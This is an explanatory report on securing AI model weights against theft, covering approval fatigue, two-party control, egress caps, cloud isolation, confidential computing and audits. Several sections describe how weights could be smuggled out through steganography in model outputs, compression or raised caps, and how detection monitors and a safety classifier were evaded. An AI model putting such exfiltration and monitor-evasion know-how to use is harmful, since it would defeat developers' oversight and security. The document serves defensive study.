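Software records every approval and refusal, which hospitals and nuclear sites rarely do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can run commands on a developer's computer and traditionally asked for permission first. Anthropic found that developers stopped paying close attention to these requests, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

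According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate is not alarming in itself. By contrast, users reject 39% of plans, in which the assistant sets out what it intends to do. The gap suggests that people read more closely when the decision is less routine, but it does not measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan they simply dislike.

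Anthropic tested people's attention in a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program trained to recognise harmful actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

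Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with the classifier, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Someone approving access to a company's most valuable file, with her name in the log, would probably be more careful than the 13.6% figure suggests. The decline over a session seems more likely to occur outside the test, since it fits what happened at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences there and set off several alarms. Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them.

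Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Norman described this behaviour in 2004, arguing that the most dedicated workers will defeat security measures that stop them from getting their work done. The likely equivalent for model weights is an engineer who keeps a private copy to avoid waiting for approval at night. An approval rule that is too slow could therefore lead people to make untracked copies, which the rule cannot protect.

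### What carries over to model weights

Hospital studies mostly measure honest mistakes, such as a nurse misreading a label, which are easier to catch than theft in one respect because nobody tries to hide them. A thief writes a request to look ordinary, and the approver starts from the thief's account, so the check is heavily primed. For this reason, the hospital results probably overstate how well an approver would catch a thief.

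These studies also did not measure deterrence, which can prevent deliberate theft but not accidental errors like a nurse's. An engineer tempted to copy the weights might not try if a colleague had to approve the request, so a two-party rule may discourage insiders even if approvers are poor at spotting bad requests. Deterrence does much less against a foreign intelligence service using a stolen account, so stopping that attacker depends on the approver. If approvers approved 86% of false requests, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the risk in the earlier example with 20 authorised people would be about 30%, compared with 6% with perfect approvers and 33% with no second person.

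The evidence supports choosing an approver who knows the work well enough to judge whether a failing training run requires the full weights. It also supports having her open the incident record herself before reading the requester's explanation, which makes her check more independent. Someone on the same team has the knowledge but shares the requester's deadline and friendships, so an engineer from a neighbouring team may be a better choice.

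Requests should be rare enough for each to get several minutes of attention. The experiment with testers supports this, though a survey of 89 Italian neonatal units appears to contradict it. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors of units that checked every drug. But units with no double-checks did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checks were preventing errors. The units that checked only high-risk drugs may have started doing so because of past errors, or may report errors more honestly. The survey is a reason for caution about checking less, but it does not outweigh the experiment.

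The incident numbers that Google's engineers recommend also give the approver evidence not written by the requester. Software could also screen requests before a person sees them, so the approver could focus on what only a colleague would know, such as whether the requester is on call. Attackers would try to fool the software too. When the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks against Anthropic's classifier, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

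Reviewing access afterward can catch misuse that the approver missed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access to the company's model infrastructure and how each person uses it. Such a team cannot retrieve a stolen copy, but it may notice a thief's early attempts and can remove access that people no longer use.

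A company can also test its own approvers by planting false requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many get through. The test is reliable only if the approvers don't know when to expect the requests. Guards at Y-12 were rated "outstanding" in simulated attacks, and their contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses. Inspectors then found that managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target.

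## Limits on how fast data can leave

A thief who gets a false request approved or bypasses the approval procedure still has to move a very large file out of the protected network. An egress limit slows this step by capping how much data may leave the network in a given time.

A cap on uploads does little to protect most secrets, because a password or an encryption key can be sent in a fraction of a second of ordinary traffic. Model weights are much larger. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt suggested that, at the extreme, a cap on total uploads might protect the weights even from an attacker who fully controlled the servers that answer customers. The cap would have to be enforced by separate equipment that the attacker does not control, such as a device on the only link between those servers and the outside.

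### How much time a cap provides

A two-terabyte model takes about 4.4 hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second, 23 days at 1 megabyte per second and 231 days at 100 kilobytes per second. The extra time helps only if someone notices the theft and stops it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated a thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance of detection on any one day and *T* is the number of days the copying takes. They assumed a *p* of 0.1%, which they called highly situational. The table applies their formula to the two-terabyte model at that rate and two higher ones.

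| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Thief finishes undetected, if *p* = 0.1% | If *p* = 1% | If *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| 4 megabytes per second | 5.8 days | 99% | 94% | 74% |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 98% | 79% | 31% |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 79% | 10% | under 0.01% |

The strictest cap is almost enough to prevent theft when monitoring is good, but offers fairly weak protection when monitoring is poor. The formula probably understates the thief's risk at faster rates because it ignores the attention that heavier activity attracts, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. It also counts a theft as a failure if the defender interrupts it, on the assumption that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

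### Customers' traffic sets a minimum

A company that sells access to a model cannot set the cap below the traffic its customers need. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends 4 megabytes a second. A thief who replaced all of that traffic with weights would have the two-terabyte model in about six days.

A reader objected, in a comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), that if a thief used the whole cap to send out the weights, customers would receive nothing and somebody would presumably notice. A quieter thief would use only the spare capacity that the developer leaves for busy hours, so keeping the cap close to normal traffic matters as well as keeping it low.

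Large services may send much more. The post estimated that OpenAI sends roughly 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is 1 terabyte, so a cap alone would delay a thief by about a day. But the estimate mistakenly converts a trillion tokens at two bytes each into 500 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes, and correcting this raises OpenAI's output to about 4 terabytes a day. Another commenter, starting from Google's token totals, estimated 1 to 10 terabytes per data centre per day and models of 1 to 10 terabytes, and the reply to that comment largely agreed. Across those ranges, the cap would delay a thief by a few hours to ten days.

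Dividing the service among data centres helps if the attacker has broken into only some of them. If ten data centres each carried a tenth of the traffic in the example, with a cap to match, copying the model from one would take 58 days. An attacker who controlled all ten could copy a different piece from each and finish in about six days. Greenblatt acknowledged that a cap strict enough to protect the weights on its own might be unworkable.

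### Anthropic's preliminary limits

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had put preliminary egress limits on the secure environments that hold its weights. It described this control as more experimental than many of its other new ones, such as two-party control, which it called established good practice. Its systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expects eventually to lower the limits enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems.

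The company also wrote that it may eventually have to confine weights to "airgapped" networks, which have no outside connection, and that egress limits are a step towards this. Full isolation would be difficult for the copies that answer customers. RAND assumed that frontier models must be available online at nearly all times, which restricts how far a commercial developer can isolate them. Snapshots saved during training would be easier to isolate because they serve no customers.

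Anthropic reported that to set any limit, its staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, and that this improved their ability to detect and respond to intrusions. This benefit did not depend on a low cap. Anthropic did not give the rate in its account, so outsiders can't work out how many days its limits would have added. Anthropic also said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its security controls and the ways around them.

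### Making legitimate traffic smaller

A developer can lower the minimum by compressing answers before they cross the capped link and expanding them on the other side. Language models compress text well. A small public model runs on both sides and predicts each token, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct the prediction. A token that the small model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to send, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

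*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* reports that a general-purpose small model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, and versions tuned to particular subjects compressed them to 9%. In the running example, compressing to 9% would let the developer cut the cap from 4 megabytes to 360 kilobytes a second, so the theft would take 64 days instead of six. How much the text shrinks depends on what kind of text it is.

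Asking the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression shrank mathematics and coding answers to about 3% of their original size, though customers would then receive different wording. In a more extreme scheme, a small model outside the protected network drafts an answer and asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the network. This corrected 23% to 72% of the small model's wrong answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The researchers consider the scheme too unreliable to use yet.

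### Checking that answers are genuine

A developer can also require all outgoing data to look like answers to customers' requests, which stops an attacker from sending the weights openly. The attacker can still use steganography, which hides data inside ordinary-looking material. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, so an attacker who controls the server can encode pieces of the weights in those choices and send them to an accomplice posing as a customer.

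Brown and colleagues modelled the theft of model weights through the outputs of a service with 100 million daily users. The thief controls 200,000 of the accounts and hides data in a tenth of what they receive, the highest values that Brown and colleagues considered plausible. Their figures imply that stealing a 3.6-terabyte model would take about 16 years if each user receives ten pages of text a day. Adding one image a day shortens this to 118 days, half an hour of speech to six days, and half an hour of video to under four hours. They suggest keeping the weights on servers that send out only text and producing images and sound on separate machines.

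*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking text answers for hidden data by repeating the computation. A model chooses each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, a trusted copy of the model should make the same choices. The developer logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server rechecks a random sample. Checking takes less computation than answering, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

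Running a model twice on the same input doesn't always produce the same answer, even without tampering, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In these experiments, about 2% of tokens could legitimately have come out in more than one way, and a thief could hide data in the choice between them. Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most data anyone could send using only tokens the check would tolerate. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, it was under 0.5% of the information the answers could otherwise carry, which slows a thief by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. In the running example, six days would become about three years.

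The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. For a service that checked every one of a million tokens a second, that is the difference between 10,000 and 100 false flags each second. The slowdown also depends on several assumptions:

- the attacker has not compromised the checking server or tampered with the logs;
- the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check, or influence the random numbers;
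- every outgoing answer corresponds to an incoming request;
- the attacker has no other channel, such as the timing of replies, and no physical access to the machines.

These conditions are hard to meet because the attacker in this scenario already controls the servers that answer customers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving the checking server its own hardware and engineering team. Their experiments covered only models that generate one token at a time. Many services speed up their models by having a smaller one draft several tokens ahead, and some versions of this technique would let more hidden data through.

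They left open how a company should combine many faint signals into one alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) took up this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, contributed to both papers. Their test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*) after each answer. Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* is a weight the test sets from earlier answers. If *q* is 10% and *λ* is at its maximum of 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it.

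The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. Honest traffic does not raise the score on average, so the chance that it ever sets off a false alarm is at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating *q* raises this limit to 1%. The full test averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried this on four open models. When the simulated attacker did not know the random numbers, the test caught every attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. They also applied the 2025 paper's token-by-token rule, sounding an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This missed all of these attacks and raised false alarms on all the honest traffic. The 2025 paper had deliberately not specified when to sound an alarm, so this result is evidence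 against the simplest way of using its rule but does not refute its limit on leakage.

An attacker who knows the random numbers can hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied, but is much harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test did not detect such a leak within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service producing a million tokens a second would need about 17 years to leak two terabytes. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each, and would be all that a thief needed if they had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights.

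### Thefts that a cap does not stop

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) points out that weights can leave a data centre either over its internet connection or physically, on a disk. An egress limit affects only the first route, so the data centre also needs locked racks and controlled server rooms.

A network cap covers only the connections that pass through it. Rinberg and colleagues list other routes, including a developer who uses valid credentials to copy a model to outside storage. Administrators can also change the cap. In a cloud, network rules are usually settings in the control plane, so an attacker who can change them can raise the cap before copying the weights. This attack would be harder if two people had to approve any change to the cap and a separate team measured the traffic independently.

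A thief can also shrink the file. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, about a fourteenth of its size (they call it sixteenfold compression). They then repaired it with a little further training, equal to roughly 0.01% of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would earn about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed by the same method to about a tenth of its size, fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it received far less repair training. The researchers suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the compressed model performed.

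Nobody has shown that a frontier model would still be usable after fourteenfold compression. If one were, the 231 days in the example would fall to about 17, and the three years that answer-checking provides to about 12 weeks. The thief would have to compress the model on the compromised servers, and the extra computing might reveal the theft.

Some valuable files are small. Developers often adapt a public model by training a set of adjustments that may take up only 100 megabytes. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that a team whose normal traffic is a gigabyte a day could lose such a file in 2.4 hours.

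Finally, a patient thief can stay under the cap for months. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists many intruders who sent stolen files out in small pieces, including one group that did so to get past a 5-megabyte limit. Unlike a limit on the size of each transfer, a cap on total traffic still slows this kind of theft, but someone has to watch for long enough to notice it. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a theft lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. This argument applies more to commercial rivals than to states.

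Brown and colleagues tested a defence against slow theft. The server regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen in different weeks no longer fit together. They found that an attacker could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer of a small model, but recovering the whole model the same way appeared much harder.

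## What the cloud provider adds

Approval systems, logs and network caps usually run on machines that a cloud provider owns, so they depend on the provider's security. The provider guards the buildings, maintains the hardware and runs the virtualisation layer, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines for different customers. It also runs the control plane, the administrative layer that creates machines, grants permissions and issues credentials. The customer decides who has an account, what each account may do and where copies of its files go.

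According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, AWS supplies and monitors the hardware, software, networks and buildings, while customers can still encrypt their data, move it and decide how long to keep it. A customer can therefore expose model weights by leaving them in a public folder, even if the provider does its part. In one exposure RAND cites, the airline Pegasus left 6.5 terabytes of data in an unsecured AWS storage bucket, more than three times the size of a two-terabyte model.

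### What ordinary hosting is worth

Under RAND's SL1 benchmark, a company can keep its weights mainly on a standard cloud provider's servers, in data centres where guards and other measures keep unauthorised people away from the machines. SL2 requires guarded data centres that admit only authorised people, and RAND counts any standard provider as meeting that requirement. A young company that rents servers therefore gets physical protection it would struggle to build itself. Renting meets only the physical requirement, so at SL2 the company must still encrypt the weights with 256-bit keys, hold the keys in a key management system and keep the weights off laptops.

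From SL3 upwards, RAND calls for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data instead of the ordinary service, such as AWS GovCloud, a separate part of AWS built for government work. Machines that hold weights or their keys must not also serve other organisations, although cloud machines normally do. Every route from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. At SL4 the developer's hardware needs at least its own room, partly to prevent eavesdropping by other people's devices. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services could not meet its SL4 storage rules, though it thought a more "boutique" service might.

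RAND also says that at SL3 no third-party service may have access to the weights. A cloud host is a third party, so the developer needs some assurance that the host can store and process the weights without being able to read them. Providers offer several relevant mechanisms, which differ in whom they keep out.

### Keys that stay in the provider's hardware

A key management service usually uses two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key, which stays inside the service's tamper-resistant hardware, encrypts the data key. The developer stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights. When a server needs the weights, it sends the encrypted data key to the service. The service checks the server's permission, decrypts the data key and sends it back. The server then uses the data key to decrypt the weights.

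Someone who steals a disk or copies the stored file gets nothing usable, because both the weights and their data key are encrypted. Nobody can copy the master key, and the service can log every use of it. The developer can withdraw a server's permission at any time, but this doesn't affect any data key the server has already received.

The weak point is the permission to get the data key. The service identifies a caller by its credentials, so anyone who can act as the server's account, including an intruder who has taken it over, gets the key without breaking any encryption. The service's rules are another target, since an administrator who can edit them can add a new caller.

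Customers must also trust the people who run the service. AWS says it administers its key management service only through automation and restricted interfaces, and that these protect customers' content from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure". Providers also hold their own keys, such as those that sign login credentials, and intruders have stolen some of Microsoft's.

### Keeping the provider's staff out

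On a conventional virtualised server, whoever administers the physical machine can usually read the memory of every virtual machine on it. When weights are in use, this access matters more than encryption in storage, because the server has already decrypted them.

One answer is for the provider to keep this access but ask the customer's permission each time an engineer wants to use it, for example to repair a fault. The engineer and the customer's approver then have separate interests. However, the approver has to judge a stranger's request about a system she can't see, and refusing may leave her own service broken. Because the provider's own software enforces the arrangement, it also restrains a dishonest engineer much better than it restrains a provider acting under a government order.

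The other answer is to build servers that staff cannot log in to. AWS says it has done this with Nitro, the system behind its virtual machines since 2018. Nitro moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards that AWS designs, adds a security chip that checks the server's basic software at startup, and minimizes the hypervisor, the program that separates virtual machines. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro server or read a virtual machine's memory or encrypted storage. Staff maintain the servers through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

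Weights are used on GPUs and similar chips, so it matters whether the design covers those too. AWSInsider (2024) quoted AWS as saying that it does, both for virtual machines with GPUs and for those with AWS's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia.

The public evidence for these claims includes an outside review. In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine seven of them. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the resulting report, concluded that the design fully supported all seven:

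- AWS employees have no way to log in to the underlying server;
- no administrative command can reach customer content on it;
- employees have no way to read content on its local storage or on encrypted storage volumes;
- employees have no way to read encrypted network traffic;
- administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation;
- the system always logs them;
- the servers run only tested, signed software, which no employee can install directly.

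The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing its protections. Such procedures at other companies particularly worried RAND's experts. Operators' credentials expire quickly, and quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan compared a malicious operator's potential damage to that of a small hardware failure. The operator might take some machines out of service but could not read what was on them.

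The review is much weaker evidence about the system as built. The reviewers interviewed AWS's engineers and read internal documents, but they did no hands-on testing and did not examine the code of particular components. They left out the hypervisor, the Nitro cards and their software, the buildings, and AWS's general control services for virtual machines. They could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the finished system matched the design. They state these limits plainly in their report. Liguori, an AWS executive, largely omits them from *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, an announcement that refers readers to the report for its scope. An AWS (2026) slide presentation still cites the 2023 review as affirming all of Nitro's security claims.

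The same slides mention a 2026 technical paper on how AWS isolates customers from one another, and a commitment in AWS's service terms on staff access. A contract gives the customer grounds to sue and AWS a strong reason to be careful, but it does not recover stolen weights.

A flaw in the hypervisor, which the reviewers did not examine, could let one customer's virtual machine read another's memory. RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines with other organisations guards against this. A corrupt software update could do more damage, because every Nitro server accepts software that AWS has signed. Redford and Kuan judged that AWS's development process would stop a lone operator or developer from introducing such an update. Their judgement has little bearing on what AWS could do if its management, or a government with power over it, decided to act, and specialists disagree about whether to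 trust the host on that point.

Nitro leaves two gaps that the customer has to close. Redford and Kuan noted that the claim about stored data does not cover unencrypted storage volumes, which customers can still choose. The customer's administrators can also log in to its virtual machines. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests that customers with very sensitive data build machine images that block access by their own staff too.

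### Approval as a cloud feature

A provider can also build two-party control into the cloud itself. In AWS's version, a customer names a team of approvers and sets how many of them must agree. When someone attempts a protected action, AWS holds it until that many approve. According to AWS, once every approver has accepted an invitation, changes to the team need the team's own approval, so an administrator cannot add members alone.

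AWS's multi-party approval covers very few actions, although it seems like the kind of rule a developer would want for its weights. *What is Multi-party approval?* lists operations in only two services. In AWS Backup, a team can control who gains access to a specially isolated backup vault from a separate recovery account, a method meant for use when intruders may have compromised the main account. In Payment Cryptography, a service for banks and card processors, AWS (2026) added the import of root certificates, which determine whose keys the system trusts, in April 2026. The list does not include reading a file from ordinary storage or changing the rules on an encryption key. A developer could use the feature to protect backup copies of its weights, but it still needs its own approval system for the main copy, like the proxies and temporary grants that Google uses.

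In February 2026, AWS began requiring the feature's approvers to confirm each vote with a six-digit code sent to their registered email address (AWS, 2026). AWS said this would stop administrators of the login system from resetting an approver's credentials and voting in her name. Requiring several approvers had therefore offered little protection against such an administrator, who could have voted as each of them in turn. An administrator who also runs the company's email could presumably still read the codes.

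AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test requests, added in March, that show whether approvers still respond. Approvers leave or lose interest, and a team that has shrunk without anyone noticing may be unable to approve anything in an emergency. The tests cannot show whether approvers read what they approve. A company would have to check that by planting false requests.

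### Releasing the key only to approved software

Confidential computing addresses the permission problem in ordinary key management, where any caller with the right credentials can get the key. The key service instead gives the key only to a machine whose chip can prove what software it is running. A paper that Anthropic published with the security company Irregular uses the definition from an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium. That definition requires the protected environment to be based in hardware and able to attest to what it contains. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the technique was extended from ordinary processors to GPUs in 2023.

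AWS uses the term more broadly, and its page on confidential computing describes it as "always on" in Nitro, with no change to the customer's code. A customer who relies on that alone is trusting AWS's claim that its staff cannot see inside the machine. AWS also offers tools that produce signed evidence of what a machine is running, but that evidence depends on hardware AWS designs. With processors from AMD or Intel and GPUs from NVIDIA, the chip maker vouches for the evidence and a different company runs the data centre, so an attacker might have to defeat or recruit both.

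A recent example shows the process in detail. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE promoted an open specification called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on machines that they control, such as a government's own cloud, but the same exchange would work between a developer and its cloud host. The manifest is a small file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software allowed to use them. Both the developer and the custodian, the organisation that operates the key service, sign it. As Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* and Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describe it, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

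1. The server starts a virtual machine in a protected environment, where the processor encrypts the machine's memory. The hardware records a measurement, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the software. A changed program produces a different measurement.
2. The machine asks the key broker, the service that holds the decryption key, for access. The broker replies with a random challenge that it will accept only once, so an attacker cannot reuse an old answer.
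3. The machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs a report that ties together the challenge, the measurement and the public key. If the policy calls for it, the GPU supplies signed evidence as well.
4. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chip maker, that nobody has revoked them, that the challenge is current and that the manifest lists the measurement. If any check fails, it releases nothing.
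5. The broker locks the weights' key with the machine's temporary public key and sends it.
6. The machine unlocks the key and decrypts the weights inside the protected environment.

The temporary keys in steps 3 and 5 stop an attacker from passing off an honest machine's report as her own. She could forward the report to the broker, but only the honest machine could decrypt the key the broker sent back.

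Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive who wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's article, ran the public example with two measurements. The broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused the other because it was not on the list. This shows only that the decision logic works, because the example runs the broker and the workload as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The software passes all 91 cases in the project's test suite, but OPAQUE wrote the tests, which also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

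OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it had run the real exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The release came with no outside test of that claim. The specification is a developer preview, so it is better evidence of how such a system should work than of how well one works in practice.

Attestation also has limits that would remain in a finished product. A measurement identifies the software but does not assess its quality. Siddique gives the example of a program with a function for exporting the weights, which would still have that function after approval. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise excludes flaws in the program that answers users, and programs that write confidential data into their own logs. A signature can be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret, because the broker cannot tell whether the signature came from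 the chip or from an attacker who extracted its key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

The proof also goes out of date, because a machine that was sound when it started may not be sound a month later. The manifest therefore requires the machine to renew its authorisation at a set interval or stop serving and erase the key. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, likewise covers repeated attestation and how often to require it. But a renewal rule works only if the software follows it, and Siddique acknowledged that a program's record of erasing the key does not prove that the key has gone from memory.

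RAND included confidential computing in its SL4 benchmark because the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, even though RAND doubted in 2024 that the GPU version was ready for production. The benchmark requires that the weights' key exist only inside the protected environment, that the environment run only audited and signed code that cannot output weights, and that the hardware resist physical attack. RAND noted that the GPU versions available then did not meet the last requirement.

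### Putting the layers together

Together, these parts address a gap in the two-party rule. Programs have standing permission to load the weights without approval, and an intruder can use that permission. With attested key release, two people approve changes to the list of software that may have the key, and the key service automatically checks each server against the list.

Suppose an engineer has improved the program that answers customers. A colleague reviews the code, and a build system that neither of them controls turns it into a machine image and computes the image's measurement. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* recommends leaving unnecessary software out of the image and disabling the tools that let administrators log in. The engineer then asks to add the new measurement to the release policy, and a second person from another team approves. When demand rises and the company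 starts fifty more servers, each one attests, the key service checks that its measurement is in the policy, and the server loads the weights without further approval. Separate equipment enforces an egress limit on the answers the servers send out.

The approver has an easier job here than with a request to read the weights. Software can confirm that the measurement matches code that colleagues have reviewed, and requests come when the program changes, not every time a server starts. She still has to make sure somebody removes the old measurement. If it stays on the list after the company fixes a security flaw, an attacker who controls the servers could start the old version, which would pass attestation and receive the key.

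The egress limit is outside the protected environment because attestation cannot detect when an intruder has tricked an approved program into leaking data. In the running example, the limit makes such a theft take about six days. A decryption key is small enough to leak under any limit, so the developer should also restrict downloads of the encrypted file and encrypt each copy under a different key.

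NVIDIA's threat model also excludes a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Anyone who can change the release policy alone can approve a program that copies out the weights, and every chip will then correctly attest that it is running that program. Two-party control therefore has to cover the policy, the accounts of the people who approve changes to it, and any emergency procedure that bypasses it. If it covers only engineers' requests to read the weights, an attacker will target the policy instead.

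If the approval system, the key service and the network cap are all controlled from one cloud account, a thief who controls the account's top administrator can switch off all three. This is the common-cause failure that limited how far the risk could fall in the earlier illustration. RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It counts a layer only if it would hold after all the others had failed, so these three controls would count as one. A developer can separate them by running the key service on its own hardware or with a second provider, and by putting the network cap in a physical device.

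Separation adds a risk of disruption. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for a system that fails closed, meaning it refuses to release the key whenever a check fails. An outage at the second provider or a mistyped measurement would stop new servers from starting, though servers that already hold the key might carry on until their next renewal. Companies facing that risk will want an emergency route to the key, which also needs at least two people.

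The design does not bring a large commercial service up to SL4 either. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires hardware that caps all data leaving the protected setup. Its example of a suitable cap is 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. The service in the running example sends about 126 terabytes a year, more than 1,200 times that cap, and would still send more than 100 times the cap after compressing its answers to 9% of their size. RAND wrote that the right threshold needs more research. Unless it turns out to be far higher, a developer would have to keep its most dangerous models off large public services, divide the service among a great many isolated setups, or accept less protection than SL4 requires.

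The table matches attackers to the layer that should stop them in this design.

| Attacker | Layer that should stop them | What defeats the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who steals a disk or copies the stored file | Encryption with a key management service | Access to an account that may use the key |
| A dishonest engineer, or an outsider using her account | Two-party approval, plus software that blocks direct reads | A deceived approver, or an accomplice |
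| A dishonest administrator at the cloud provider | Servers without staff logins, or confidential computing | A corrupt update to the provider's own system, or physical access |
| One administrator of the key-release policy | Two-party approval of policy changes | Control over the approvers' accounts |
| An intruder who exploits a flaw in the approved program | Egress limit and monitoring, which slow the theft | About six days without detection in the running example, or a leaked key and an encrypted copy |
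| An intruder in the provider's control plane | Confidential computing, with the key service kept elsewhere | A key service that obeys the same control plane |
| Someone with physical access to the server | Guards and locked rooms, and confidential computing in part | Laboratory techniques against the chip |

Most of the rows describe one person or one compromised system. An attacker with the resources of RAND's OC5 could attempt several of these attacks at once, and would probably prefer those in the last three rows because they need no cooperation from the developer's staff.

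### What audits examine

Cloud providers and AI developers often cite audits as evidence that their controls work, and two of these audits are mentioned frequently in security documents.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines the controls a company describes for keeping its systems secure. The company can add other subjects, such as availability and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, which auditors judge largely from samples of records.

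FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing, authorising and continuously monitoring cloud services. Its assessors test each service against controls from NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that also defines dual authorisation, and more controls apply when a breach could do more harm. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes matching the controls of FedRAMP High, the most demanding list, but not obtaining the certificate. This is one of dozens of items at SL4, so a FedRAMP High authorisation alone does not mean that a cloud service meets SL4.

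Both audits give real assurance about routine matters, such as whether a provider removes the accounts of people who leave, but they cover far less of what protects weights. An audit of the provider does not examine whether a customer has given a hundred people permission to copy a model. An audit of the developer might, but auditors who sample access requests would see that a second person had approved each one and could not easily tell whether that person had read it. Neither audit is designed to measure how well a system would withstand a state's intelligence service, and passing one is little evidence against undiscovered flaws.

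RAND calls for more direct tests. At SL3, a highly skilled outside team tries to break in with substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's credentials. At SL4, the developer also places software inside the protected environment that continually tries to reach the internet, to check that the isolation still works. A team also starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out.

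## Laboratory attacks on the hardware that protects weights in use

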